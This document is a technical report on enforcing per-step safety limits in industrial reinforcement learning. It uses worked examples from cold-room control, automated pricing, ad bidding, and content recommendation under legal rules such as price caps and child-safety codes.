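# Per-Step Safety Limits for Reinforcement Learning in Industry

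## What a per-step limit requires

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and uses the resulting rewards to learn a decision rule. Companies use it to set prices, make recommendations and run equipment. Such a system is usually meant to increase one quantity, such as revenue or energy savings, while keeping another low, such as a temperature. A per-step limit requires the second quantity to stay at or below a fixed threshold at every decision. A cumulative limit restricts only the sum or average over many decisions, so a low value at one decision can offset a high value at another.

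Research papers call per-step limits instantaneous, stage-wise, step-wise or state-wise constraints. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) rank them among the most common constraints in real applications and among the most challenging.

### The decision process

For example, a controller for a cold room in a food warehouse might read the room temperature, the weather forecast and the delivery schedule once an hour, then pick a power setting for the compressor. The readings are the state, s, and the setting is the action, a. The reward, r, is the electricity saved. The cost, c, is the quantity to keep low, which here is the highest temperature the room reaches during the hour, scaled so that 2 °C is 0 and 12 °C is 1. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It either always picks the same action for a given state or draws one at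 random with set probabilities.

Each hourly choice is one step. The room then moves to a new state, partly by chance, because nobody controls how long a driver leaves the door open. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that affects what comes next. If the stock spoils above 7 °C, the threshold, τ, is 0.5.

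### Three forms of limit

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a limit. Three of them carry most of the argument. With cₜ for the cost at step t, n for the number of steps and B for a total budget, they are:

- expected cumulative cost: E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ B
- cumulative cost with certainty: P(c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B) = 1
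- cost within the threshold at every step: P(cₜ ≤ τ) = 1 for every t

E is the average over all the ways the day could go, and P is a probability. (Many papers also give later costs less weight, which doesn't affect what follows.) Under the expected form, a day can go over budget if other days make up for it. If the total must stay within budget with certainty, one day can no longer make up for another, but one hour still can, while the per-step form allows neither. Anyone using ready-made software should check which form it enforces, because in 2024 the popular packages mostly implemented the two cumulative forms.

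If the cold room runs for five hours with costs of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the temperature is 11 °C in the third hour and 4 °C in the others. The average cost is 0.34, below the threshold of 0.5. A cumulative budget of 2.5, five times the threshold, would have 0.8 left over. But the third hour exceeds the per-step limit by 0.4, or 4 °C, and the stock is lost.

A stricter cumulative budget can enforce a per-step limit, but it also rules out harmless behavior. In this example, a budget of 0.5 for the whole five hours would keep every hour within 0.5, because costs are never negative. It would also forbid five harmless hours at 0.2 each, which add up to 1.0. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove something similar for the case where the running total of costs may never exceed the budget. Policies designed to limit expected cost can exceed such a budget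 by any amount, and shrinking the budget until they comply can make them arbitrarily worse than the best compliant policy.

The two forms of limit that must hold with certainty are closely related. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) rewrite a cumulative limit as a per-step limit whose threshold is the remaining budget. With B = 2.5, the cold room's successive thresholds would be 2.5, 2.3, 2.1, 1.2 and 1.0, so the bad hour, at 0.9, would be well within its threshold of 2.1. An operator can check either form hour by hour, but unused allowance carries over only under the cumulative limit, not under a fixed per-step limit.

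Measuring how badly a system breaks a per-step limit needs the same care about offsetting. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use the total violation, which adds up only the positive excesses:

total violation = max(c₁ − τ, 0) + … + max(cₙ − τ, 0)

The total violation for the five hours is 0.4. Adding the signed differences instead would give −0.8, which would wrongly suggest that the system stayed well within the limit throughout. Total violation is the same for a single excess of 0.4 as for forty excesses of 0.01, so a report on a running system should also give the number of breaches.

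### Mean cost and realised cost

The per-step limit above applies to the cost that actually occurs, but much of the theory uses a weaker condition that limits only the expected cost. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) call an action safe if its expected cost is at most τ. (A contextual bandit is a simpler decision process, in which actions do not influence later states.) An action that costs 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise costs 0 has a mean cost of 0.4, so it counts as safe at τ = 0.5. Over a thousand uses, however, it exceeds the limit about 400 times, by 0.5 each time. Zuo and colleagues compute total violation from mean costs, so by their definition the total here is zero.

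Averaging can also enter through the policy. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and a policy tosses a coin between an action that always costs 0 and one that always costs 1. The policy's mean cost is 0.5, which meets the threshold, but half of its decisions cost twice that. In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025) limit the policy's mean cost in this way, and they state that a single action or a realised cost can exceed τ. However, they apply the limit to each incoming case separately, not to the average across cases. In their example of a clinical trial, two patients with risks of 0.1 and 0.8 would average 0.45 and pass a limit of 0.5 on the whole population, although the second patient's risk exceeds it.

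A method's name does not establish whether it enforces a limit at every step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to satisfy its constraints "in expectation", although "state-wise" suggests that they hold in every state.

A limit on the mean cost suits the clinical trial. The cost there is 1 if the patient suffers an adverse event and 0 if not, so the mean cost is the probability of the event. A doctor wants a ceiling on that probability, since limiting the realised cost with certainty would forbid every treatment that carries any risk. Temperature is different. The damage to the fish depends on the room's actual temperature, so limiting the expected temperature does not ensure their safety. Mean limits suit costs that record whether an event happened, provided that the real requirement is a ceiling on its probability.

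The gap can be large for costs of the other kind. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, simulated runs of 10,000 decisions in which stronger actions made the cost both higher and more variable. A method that limited the mean cost let the realised cost exceed the threshold in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the threshold, and in 20% at τ = 0.5. A method that limited the realised cost did so in 0.02%. The first method satisfied its own definition of the limit, so its higher rate reflects the difference between the two definitions and is not evidence of a faulty algorithm.

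The second method requires P(cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated probability of exceeding the threshold τ. To meet this requirement, it keeps a safety margin between the predicted cost and the threshold. For an action at full strength, the mean cost plus κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) must not exceed τ, where κ describes how widely the cost scatters. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.3, so at τ = 0.5 the mean may be no higher than about 0.2. Keeping the mean this low gives up a lot of reward, which is presumably part of the appeal of mean limits.

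δ applies to each step separately, so an hourly controller with δ = 0.01 may break the limit about once every four days. Setting δ to about 0.0004 is enough to keep the chance of any breach in a day below 1%, because the chance of at least one breach in 24 steps is at most the sum of the chances for each step.

### Why the current step is not enough

A controller can stay within the limit now and still make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the cold room is at 5 °C, and a delivery will let warm air in during the second of two hours. The controller has two settings, low and full.

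| Hour | Temperature at start | Setting | Peak | Cost | Temperature at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 °C | low | 6 °C | 0.4 | 6 °C |
| 1 | 5 °C | full | 5 °C | 0.3 | 3 °C |
| 2 (delivery) | 6 °C | low | 12 °C | 1.0 | – |
| 2 (delivery) | 6 °C | full | 9 °C | 0.7 | – |
| 2 (delivery) | 3 °C | low | 9 °C | 0.7 | – |
| 2 (delivery) | 3 °C | full | 6 °C | 0.4 | – |

In the first hour, both settings stay within the limit of 0.5, and low power saves electricity. But low power leaves the room at 6 °C, and from there every setting breaks the limit. A check on the first hour alone would have let the controller choose low power.

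The remedy is to work backwards from the end, and the recursion that Zuo and colleagues give does this. Treat every state after the last step as safe. Then, for each step t from the last to the first:

- an action is viable in state s if its cost is at most τ and every possible next state is safe at step t + 1
- a state is safe at step t if it has at least one viable action

In symbols, with Aₜ(s) for the viable actions and Sₜ for the safe states:

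Aₜ(s) = { a : cₜ(s, a) ≤ τ, and every possible next state is in Sₜ₊₁ }

Sₜ = { s : Aₜ(s) is not empty }

(The paper also calls these actions "safe". This report calls them "viable" to distinguish them from safe actions in a narrower sense, which the operator knows in advance will respect the limit, often because the existing system already takes them.) In the second hour, 3 °C is a safe state because full power works there, but 6 °C is not. So in the first hour, low power fails the test despite its cost of 0.4, and full power passes.

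The recursion includes every possible next state, regardless of its probability. If the compressor trips once in a hundred hours at full power and leaves the room at 6 °C, full power is no longer viable either, and the starting state is no longer safe. The user must also know which next states are possible. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, assume this knowledge from the start, because a learner that overlooks a bad next state will eventually land in it. The number of attempts needed to discover such a state by trial is inversely proportional to its probability.

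The recursion does not cover what happens after step n, but a warehouse runs indefinitely. Control engineers handle this by requiring a set of states in which some action is always available that keeps the system in the set, so it can stay there indefinitely. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call this property control invariance and treat it as the central notion of safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the allowable set, where the constraints hold now, from the safe set, where the controller can keep satisfying them. Just before the delivery, 6 °C is in the allowable set but outside the safe set, because the controller cannot keep satisfying the constraints from there.

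Checking the current cost is enough if every state offers some action that costs at most τ and leads to a safe state, because every state is then safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume roughly this when they give their learner an emergency stop that resets the system from any state, though they acknowledge that stops can be expensive where they need human help. Many machines can be switched off safely, but a cold room cannot, because it warms up when the compressor is off.

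This may explain why surveys disagree about how hard per-step limits are to handle. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier than cumulative limits, while Zhao and colleagues put them among the hardest. Checking one cost against one threshold is easy, but avoiding states from which a violation is inevitable can be hard, depending on the system's dynamics.

### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

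An action limit applies to the action itself. For example, a compressor may run at no more than 80% power, or a price may not exceed a ceiling. The program can check exactly whether an action is within the limit before taking it. An outcome limit applies to what follows the action, such as the temperature an hour later, which the program can only predict before it acts.

For an action limit, the cost is a known function of the state and the action, c(s, a). For an outcome limit, it also depends on the next state, so Shi and colleagues write it as c(s, a, s′) and call an action unsafe if any possible next state s′ would push the cost over the threshold. The mean and realised costs can therefore differ only under an outcome limit, provided that an action limit is checked against the action the policy has drawn and not the policy's average action. An action limit also needs no safety margin,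 because margins absorb prediction errors and the comparison is exact.

Even with exact checks, a controller still has to look ahead. Suppose the compressor setting can change by at most 10 points an hour, and the grid operator caps it at 60% from three o'clock. A controller at 80% at two o'clock can only get down to 70% by three, so every setting at three breaks at least one of the two rules. The recursion is still necessary, but here it uses known numbers and needs no temperature prediction.

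Many real requirements mix the two kinds, and it helps to separate them early. A team can then enforce the power ceiling with one line of code and focus its modelling effort on the temperature.

### When a limit has to hold at every step

Per-step limits reduce reward and are hard to satisfy, so three questions should be used to check whether a requirement really is a per-step limit.

The right kind of limit depends on whether later steps can repair the excess. If the warehouse pays for electricity by the month, an hour of heavy use followed by hours of light use does no lasting harm, so a cumulative limit is appropriate. No later step can restore spoiled fish. Fuel, McMahan and Zhu's main example, is an intermediate case. A vehicle can refuel later, but it "cannot run on expected or future gas", so its running total of fuel used must stay within the tank's capacity at every point of the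 journey, even though a later stop would lower that total.

A per-step limit requires a cost that an engineer can trace to one decision. Compressor wear builds up over thousands of starts, and no single start has a wear cost that can sensibly be compared with a threshold, so a cap on starts per day works better. Unwanted notifications are a harder case. Pacchiano and colleagues base each notification's cost on the probability that the customer opts out, which is reasonable only if the state records how many messages that customer has recently received. Otherwise the model attributes the irritation caused by earlier notifications to the last one.

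A per-step limit is needed if a single breach can trigger the harm or the legal liability, even if the breach could be offset in the accounts afterwards. Shi and colleagues give the examples of a power-grid blackout, a car crash, and a robot that one bad movement can damage. A single breach can also create legal liability without physical damage. If a statute penalises each sale above a price ceiling, a cheaper sale the next day does not undo the offence, even if the average customer has lost nothing. Where a brief excess does little harm, Schoellig and colleagues describe a milder option, the soft constraint, which permits a temporary violation at a penalty, so the controller can still choose an action when none meets the limit.

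Some requirements can't be expressed directly as either a per-step limit or an average limit. Suppose the stock survives one warm hour in a day but not two. A fixed temperature threshold at every step would forbid even the one safe hour, while a limit on the daily average could allow two. The solution is to add the day's count of warm hours so far to the state and require that count to be at most one at every step.

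## Pricing and bidding: which limits apply to each decision

Many limits on an automated price are action limits, such as a ceiling, a floor above unit cost or a maximum change from yesterday's price. Outcome limits apply when a price could lead customers to order more than the warehouse holds or draw more power than a cable can carry. Bidding for advertising space resembles pricing, but most of its limits are cumulative, because an advertiser who overpays in the morning can usually make up for it by the evening.

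| Limit | Kind | Usual way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, or floor above unit cost | action limit | clip the price |
| Maximum change from yesterday | action limit | clip, with yesterday's price stored |
| Emergency price cap | action limit | clip, with the pre-emergency price stored |
| Stock or seats available | outcome limit | stop selling |
| Load on a power line | outcome limit | use only prices that are safe under every plausible response |
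| Advertising budget for the day | cumulative limit | stop bidding |
| Return on advertising spend | cumulative limit | lower later bids |

### Limits on the price itself

Clipping replaces a price outside the permitted range with the nearest price inside it. If L is the lowest permitted price and U the highest, a proposed price p becomes

min(max(p, L), U)

Suppose a shop buys an item for €8, prices it at least 10% above cost and at most €15, and changes the price by at most 10% a day. The item sold for €10 yesterday. The cost rule would allow a price as low as €8.80, but the daily rule requires a price between €9 and €11, so L is 9 and U is 11. If the policy proposes €12.40, the shop charges €11.

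The formula gives no warning when two limits conflict. If the supplier raises the unit cost to €11, the floor becomes €12.10 while the daily rule still sets U at €11. No price meets both limits, yet the formula returns €11, and the shop sells at cost. The shop has to decide in advance which limit to relax or whether to stop selling the item. It should also check the limits last, using the amount the customer pays, because a 20% voucher applied after clipping turns €9 into €7.20, which is below even the original cost.

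The best-known failures of automated pricing come from programs that lacked a price floor or ceiling. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering new copies of a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars each. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly 27%. The higher price peaked at over $23 million, which a $100 book would reach in about 52 rounds at that rate. Any ceiling would have stopped the increase. In December 2014 a fault in a British repricing service, RepricerExpress, cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon to one penny for about an hour, which a floor would have prevented. Neither case involved reinforcement learning, but a learner that explores prices could arrive at the same numbers and would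 also need a floor and a ceiling, which take two lines of code.

People also sell below cost, sometimes on purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a field experiment on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, in which a learned policy marked down 500 luxury products while staff priced 2,000 similar ones. The staff cut prices below cost to clear stock, and their profit per visitor turned negative (−0.04 on a rescaled measure, compared with 0.16 for the learned policy). The learned policy chose from bands within each product's historical price range, so it had a floor and a ceiling. That floor isn't necessarily above cost, because the range may include a past clearance price that was below cost.

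### Legal limits

Emergency price caps are the clearest legal example of a per-step limit. After an emergency declaration in California, section 396 of the state's Penal Code forbids sellers of food, fuel, building materials and other essentials from charging more than 10% above their price just before the declaration, unless higher costs explain the increase. The cap applies to each sale, and a limit on daily price changes would not enforce it, since three daily rises of 5% compound to 15.8%. The software has to store the pre-declaration price, and staff need a way to switch the cap on for the products and areas it covers.

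Texas instead prohibits "exorbitant or excessive" prices for necessities during a declared disaster. A program needs a numerical limit to clip prices, so the company's lawyers have to choose one. A court could still find a price below that limit excessive.

Recent laws on algorithmic pricing mostly do not limit the price itself. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice beside any price that an algorithm set using the customer's personal data, but it does not restrict what that price can be. California's Assembly Bill 325, in effect from January 2026, targets competitors' use of a common pricing algorithm to restrain trade, and the coercion of others into adopting its recommendations. The offence lies in the arrangement between companies, so no ceiling or floor on an individual price can ensure compliance.

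A check on a single price cannot detect a breach of rules against unequal treatment, because those rules compare prices and each price might be acceptable on its own. In the Tmall experiment, and in a hotel experiment that Rawat also covers, the companies could not charge different customers different prices at the same time. Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, report a similar difficulty at an airline, where randomised prices for otherwise indistinguishable customers raised legal and ethical concerns. The simplest remedy is to publish one price per product at any moment. A learner can still vary prices over time or between markets, but it learns more slowly than if it could vary them between customers.

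### Prices that protect a power network

A seller has to rely on price to enforce an outcome limit only if it has no better way to do so. Airlines can usually stop selling tickets instead. The benchmark policies in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2026) close an itinerary as soon as any of its flights lacks enough seats, so a price that is too low loses revenue but cannot oversell the plane. An electricity supplier that has announced tomorrow's prices can't easily turn customers away, so if they all respond by charging their cars at once, the line overloads.

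Suppose the load on a line is 120 − 2p, where p is the price, and the line can carry 80. Then 120 − 2p ≤ 80, so p must be at least 20. If the supplier knows only that load falls by between 1.5 and 2.5 for each unit of price, it has to plan for the weakest response, 120 − 1.5p, and p must be at least 26.7. Prices between 20 and 26.7 are also safe, but the supplier can't know that yet. Once data show that load falls by at least 1.8 per unit of price, the minimum price drops to 22.2. Because the supplier is uncertain how customers will respond, it has to enforce the load limit through a minimum price, which it can lower as it learns more.

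A legal price cap can be lower than this floor. If a regulator caps the price at 25, no permitted price is certain to be safe until the supplier knows that the slope is at least 1.6. The supplier can't find out by trying prices, because every permitted price might overload the line. It would need evidence from another source, or a method other than price, such as contracts that let it switch off water heaters.

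Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Safe Pricing Mechanisms for Distributed Resource Allocation with Bandit Feedback*, solve the general version, with many customers and many limits. Their model gives customer i an average consumption of

xᵢ = hᵢ(pᵢ) · θᵢ

Here hᵢ is a known list of ways in which appliances respond to price, such as a car charger with a particular deadline, and θᵢ is the unknown amount of each in the customer's home. Each network limit has the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c, with known coefficients. The algorithm works as follows:

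1. The operator sets an upper bound on the size of each θᵢ, for example from worst-case estimates of the appliances in a home. It then finds the prices that would respect every limit, with some room to spare, for any θ within the bounds. These are the initial safe prices.
2. For an opening period, the algorithm draws prices at random from this set and records how much customers consume.
3. It estimates θ by regularised least squares and builds a confidence set, a range of values that contains the true θ with high probability.
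4. It keeps only the prices that respect every limit for every θ in that range.
5. From these it picks the price that would bring the greatest benefit under the most favourable θ in the range. It observes the response, updates the estimate and repeats steps 3 to 5 the next day.

The algorithm is therefore optimistic about benefits, so it tries prices that might turn out well, but pessimistic about safety, which keeps those trials within the limits. Over T days, its total shortfall against the best safe price grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero. One version uses a measure of benefit that the operator chooses, perhaps to favour underserved districts. The other infers customers' own benefit from how they respond to prices.

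Step 1 is necessary because without a known safe price, the first day's price might be unsafe. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that finding such prices in practice may require some unsafe experimentation. The bound must also be correct, because the opening prices may be unsafe if a street has more car chargers than the operator assumed in the worst case.

The guarantee covers the whole period, so the chance of a violation does not build up each day the way it does with a separate allowance for each step. But the guarantee applies to average consumption, and daily consumption varies around that average. In the example, a price of 20 puts the average load at the line's capacity of 80, so the line is over capacity on about half of all days. If daily load is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the average must be at most 73 to keep the load within capacity on 99% of days.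 The price must then be at least 23.5, even if the slope is known to be 2.

Hutchinson and colleagues simulated 37 customers on a model of a real distribution network for 365 days, with three pricing periods a day and an initial 52 days of exploration. They ran each version of the algorithm five times and saw no violations. The simulated customers followed the response model that the algorithm assumes, so the result supports the method but is weak evidence of how real households behave. The simulations also allowed only two prices, 2 and 5, to keep the computation manageable. The proof about the shortfall does not apply to them because it requires prices that can vary continuously.

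The method handles only linear limits. The simulated network used a standard linear approximation of power flow. The exact relation between consumption and voltage is nonlinear, and Hutchinson and colleagues leave that case to later work. The model also assumes that past prices don't affect how customers respond to today's price, so the algorithm doesn't need to account for how today's price will affect later demand. This assumption is doubtful for car charging, because a driver who skipped an expensive night will probably need to charge the next night, whatever the price.

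### What deployed systems let the learner decide

The hotel experiment in Rawat's survey took place in 2015 at five Shanghai hotels of the budget chain China Lodging Group. The learner chose only the average discount on the rooms still unsold for a given night, which could be 10%, 20% or 30%. A conventional optimisation program then divided the rooms among five sales channels, such as members and online travel agencies, each with its own discount. With 40 rooms left and a recommended average of 20%, the program could offer 20 rooms at a 10% discount and 20 at 30%.

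Most of the safety comes from that short menu, because the learner could not recommend giving rooms away, even in an unfamiliar situation. The chain also restricted exploration. The learner tried a random option with a probability of 10%, but only within one discount level of the option it currently rated best. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted combination of other hotels in the city, and the chain adopted the system. The gain is statistically significant, but the trial was small, covering five hotels over four months.

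The airline pilot was larger and did not use reinforcement learning. Drissi and colleagues estimated from past bookings how likely customers were to buy a seat upgrade at different prices, then computed pricing rules. The system chose only the markup for a better seat, usually from a list of 10 to 25 values per market, while the airline's existing software continued to set the economy fare. Airlines must publish such prices as simple rules in an industry filing system, and this airline allowed at most 50 rules per market, which its pricing analysts could inspect and change. Over 17 weeks in 12 markets, upgrade revenue per booking rose by 6.9% compared with a synthetic control built from similar markets.

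The list of markups is an action limit on every price, but the other safeguards apply to totals. One limits the share of bookings whose price falls below the historical price, and another limits the share whose price rises above it. Both ignore the size of the change, so a $5 rise counts the same as a $200 rise, and only the list prevents the larger one. Because the system had no live data on available seats, it kept the predicted share of customers buying upgrades close to past levels, which limits sales on average but not on any particular flight. The airline also continued to make its own inventory adjustments while the system ran.

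In both cases the companies kept the learned part away from decisions where a mistake would be hard to contain. One drawback, which Drissi and colleagues note, is that their system cannot react to remaining seats or the pace of bookings. They expect tighter integration to bring further gains. A company that wants those gains has to let the learned part make more decisions, and then needs explicit checks for things that a short menu of options now rules out.

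### Why a single bid is rarely unsafe

A large advertiser may enter thousands of auctions an hour, so software bids on its behalf. It sets a bid level every few minutes or every half hour, and the platform scales that level by the estimated value of each advertising slot. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, argue that no individual bid is unsafe in itself, as long as the total value won over the day stays high. They therefore call an exploring policy safe if its expected daily value is no more than a fixed amount below the current policy's, which was 5% in their experiments. Overspending doesn't need to be predicted, because the campaign stops when the budget runs out.

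The argument assumes a maximum bid, because the model allows bids only between a fixed minimum and maximum. Without the maximum, a misplaced decimal point could spend the whole day's budget in one interval, and no later bid could recover it. So a bidding system still needs one per-step limit, a maximum bid, which is an action limit that clipping can enforce.

Mou and colleagues wanted to train on live auctions because their simulator was misleading. Of ten policies, the one that scored best in the simulator came ninth in live tests, and the live winner had come seventh. To explore safely, they let the learner depart from the existing policy only within a band. If the existing policy would bid b, the learner may bid anything from b − ξ to b + ξ, and only during k consecutive intervals of the day. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the width must satisfy

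ξ ≤ ε / (L × k)

where ε is the tolerated loss of value and L is the most that the value won from then on can change per unit change in the bid. Suppose the existing policy wins 1,000 units of value a day, ε is 50, L is 20 and k is 10. Then ξ is 0.25, and where the existing policy bids 3.00 the learner may bid between 2.75 and 3.25. In the worst case each of the ten intervals costs 0.25 × 20 = 5 units, which adds up to 50.

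L is hard to determine because its formula contains bounds on how many more auctions a higher bid can win and on how much the remaining budget will be worth later, and an advertiser can't read either from its records. If the true L is 40, the same band permits a loss of 100. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, where they call the band's width "intractable to determine" and add that a fixed band blocks good bids along with bad ones.

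In a live test with 1,300 advertisers on Alibaba's Taobao site, exploring within the band reduced the value won by an average of 1.83%, well inside the 5% tolerance, though some advertisers may have lost considerably more. According to Rawat, Meta chose its range by measuring the loss in performance directly. It added random noise to each bid, with a standard deviation of 5% of the bid and a hard limit of 50% either way. Doing this for two weeks on part of the traffic reduced performance by about half a percent, which was close to the most the platform would accept. Measuring the loss avoids the problem of finding L, but someone must be willing to run the first trial.

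Li and colleagues replace the band with a minimum for the day's total value, set as a fraction of a normal day's value. Before each exploratory bid, their method adds the value won so far today to the value predicted for the rest of the day if it makes this bid and then returns to a known safe policy. It allows the bid if the sum reaches the minimum. Suppose a normal day brings 1,000 and the fraction is 95%, so the minimum is 950. If the campaign has won 480 by noon and the prediction is 475, the sum is 955 and the method allows the bid. If the prediction is 460, the sum is 940 and the method uses the safe policy's bid instead.

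A good morning can therefore offset a risky afternoon. A per-step limit forbids such offsetting, which is useful here. In simulation, policies trained on data from this method improved on their starting point by 10.9%, compared with 3.3% for a fixed band and 15.2% with no safety rule. The proof holds for any exploratory policy but assumes the forecasts are correct. Li and colleagues estimated the forecasts in their simulations from past data, so the method replaces one unknown number with a prediction model. The model is at least easier to check, since each day's results show how far off it was.

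### Daily budget and return limits

Many advertisers also require a minimum return, such as three euros of sales for every euro spent. Later bids can often make up a shortfall, because lower bids typically earn a higher return. *HALO* (2025) uses this relationship to calculate how far to reduce the remaining bids to bring the day's total return back to its target. For example, a campaign that has spent €60 by midday and earned €150 has a return of 2.5. If it spends another €60 at a return of 3.5, it earns €210 more, which brings the total to €360 on €120 spent, a return of 3. This works only while the campaign has money and auctions left, so if it had already spent the full €120 at a return of 2.5, it could not have reached the target that day.

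Whether a limit on spending or return counts as a per-step limit depends on the length of a step. In Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues (2022), *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty*, a step is one day. The advertiser sets bids for several campaigns each morning, and the day's expected spending and return must both respect their limits. A poor result in one auction can be offset by other auctions that day, but not by results on other days. One reason for daily limits, Castiglioni and colleagues argue, is that limits which hold only on average allow large early violations, which alarm advertisers and lead them to abandon the software. Advertisers may also have had to enforce the limits themselves, because some platforms, such as TripAdvisor and Trivago, did not offer a daily budget setting at the time.

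They then prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee both that violations become rare over time and that the average loss of revenue shrinks to zero. If violations become rare, the total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of days, and if the average loss shrinks to zero, violations can continue at a steady rate. Suppose the permitted bids are €1.00 and €1.10, the daily budget is €100, and the higher bid spends either exactly €100 on average or very slightly more. No realistic amount of noisy data can show which is true. An algorithm that avoids the higher bid may lose revenue needlessly every day, and one that uses it may be over budget every day.

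A small tolerance removes the dilemma. If the advertiser accepts spending of up to €102, the algorithm can use the higher bid as soon as the data show that this bid keeps spending below €102. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, with suitable tolerances on the budget and the return, one algorithm violates either limit by more than its tolerance at most a constant number of times, while its average loss shrinks to zero. An advertiser with a hard limit of €100 can give the algorithm a budget of €98 and a tolerance of €2.

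The electricity algorithm, by contrast, respects every limit with high probability while its average loss shrinks to zero, because its prices can vary continuously. As its estimates improve, it can move towards the limit in smaller and smaller steps, with a smaller loss at each one. A short list of bids has no intermediate values, so the learner must either stop well below the limit or risk crossing it. The menus that made the hotel and airline systems easy to control have the same drawback wherever an outcome limit falls between two of their entries.

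## Recommendation and notifications: limits on each item shown

A recommender system picks which videos, products or articles to show someone, and a notification system decides whether to interrupt them with a message. Like the hotel and airline systems, both choose from a list, but this list may hold millions of items and change with every request, so software has to check the items instead of staff. Some items must never reach some users, and each user should receive only so many messages. Software can check both rules exactly before it acts. A company may also want to limit the expected harm of an item, such as the chance that it makes the user switch off notifications, but this is an outcome limit and is much harder to check.

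### Excluded items and quiet hours

The clearest exclusions protect children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, issues the *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* under the Online Safety Act 2023. The code recommends that certain services keep potential "primary priority content" out of children's recommendations. The term covers pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. (The consolidated text is a draft, but its pending amendments concern crisis response.) This is a per-step limit because showing a child many harmless videos doesn't make up for showing one that encourages self-harm.

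It is also an action limit, because the program can delete forbidden items from the list before the policy chooses. *Pearl* (Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning library from Meta with a function for this purpose, `filter_action`, which lets developers set the permitted actions separately for each interaction. A separate module handles limits on cumulative cost.

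The filter has to run last, after the final ranking. In the YouTube recommender that Rawat describes, a learned policy is one of several systems that nominate videos, and another model ranks the combined list. A filter inside the learned policy would miss forbidden videos that the other systems nominate. Training the policy to avoid forbidden videos is also not enough. If the policy fills a page with 15 independent draws and gives a forbidden video a probability of 0.1% on each, the video appears on 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, of pages.

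Even an exact filter depends on two labels that may be wrong, the item's category and the user's age. If a service makes 10 million recommendations a day to children, 0.1% of them would be forbidden items without a filter, and its classifier misses 5% of those, then about 500 forbidden items a day still get through. Such misses are presumably why Ofcom's measure covers potentially harmful content as well as confirmed cases, although a broader filter also removes more harmless videos. To check age, Ofcom recommends "highly effective age assurance" for services that have a recommender children can reach, allow certain kinds of harmful content, and have a medium or high risk of it.

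Limits can also depend on the time of day. Under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, platforms with feeds the law classes as addictive will need verifiable parental consent to send minors notifications at night. The Act takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), and Thompson (2025) gives the restricted hours as midnight to 6 a.m. The software should check the time at delivery, because a message queued at 11:58 p.m. may arrive after midnight.

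### Caps on messages

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes a cap for user i as

Σⱼ Σₜ zᵢⱼₜ ≤ fᵢ

where zᵢⱼₜ is 1 if the system sends message j to the user at time t and 0 if not, and fᵢ is the most messages the user may receive. The same model has room for separate caps on each channel, such as email, and for a minimum and maximum number of sends per campaign.

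A cap limits the total number of messages sent to a user in a period. Unlike an advertiser's return, this total can't fall during the period, so a program can enforce the cap exactly by checking the count before each send. The choice of period matters because a cap of five per calendar day allows ten messages between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., while a cap of five in any 24 hours does not. Campaign minimums can conflict with user caps, for example if the company has promised an advertiser a million deliveries and the caps allow only 800,000. As with conflicting price limits, the company must decide in advance which limit to relax.

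Recent deployed systems use few hard limits of this kind. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn system that allows at most one notification per user in each evaluation cycle. The policy can send the notification as a push message, show it as a badge on the app's icon or drop it, though some notifications are eligible for only some of these actions. Giving the neural network the eligible actions as an input makes an ineligible choice unlikely but not impossible, so a company that needs certainty should also remove ineligible actions from the output. The reward includes a penalty on notification volume to limit user fatigue.

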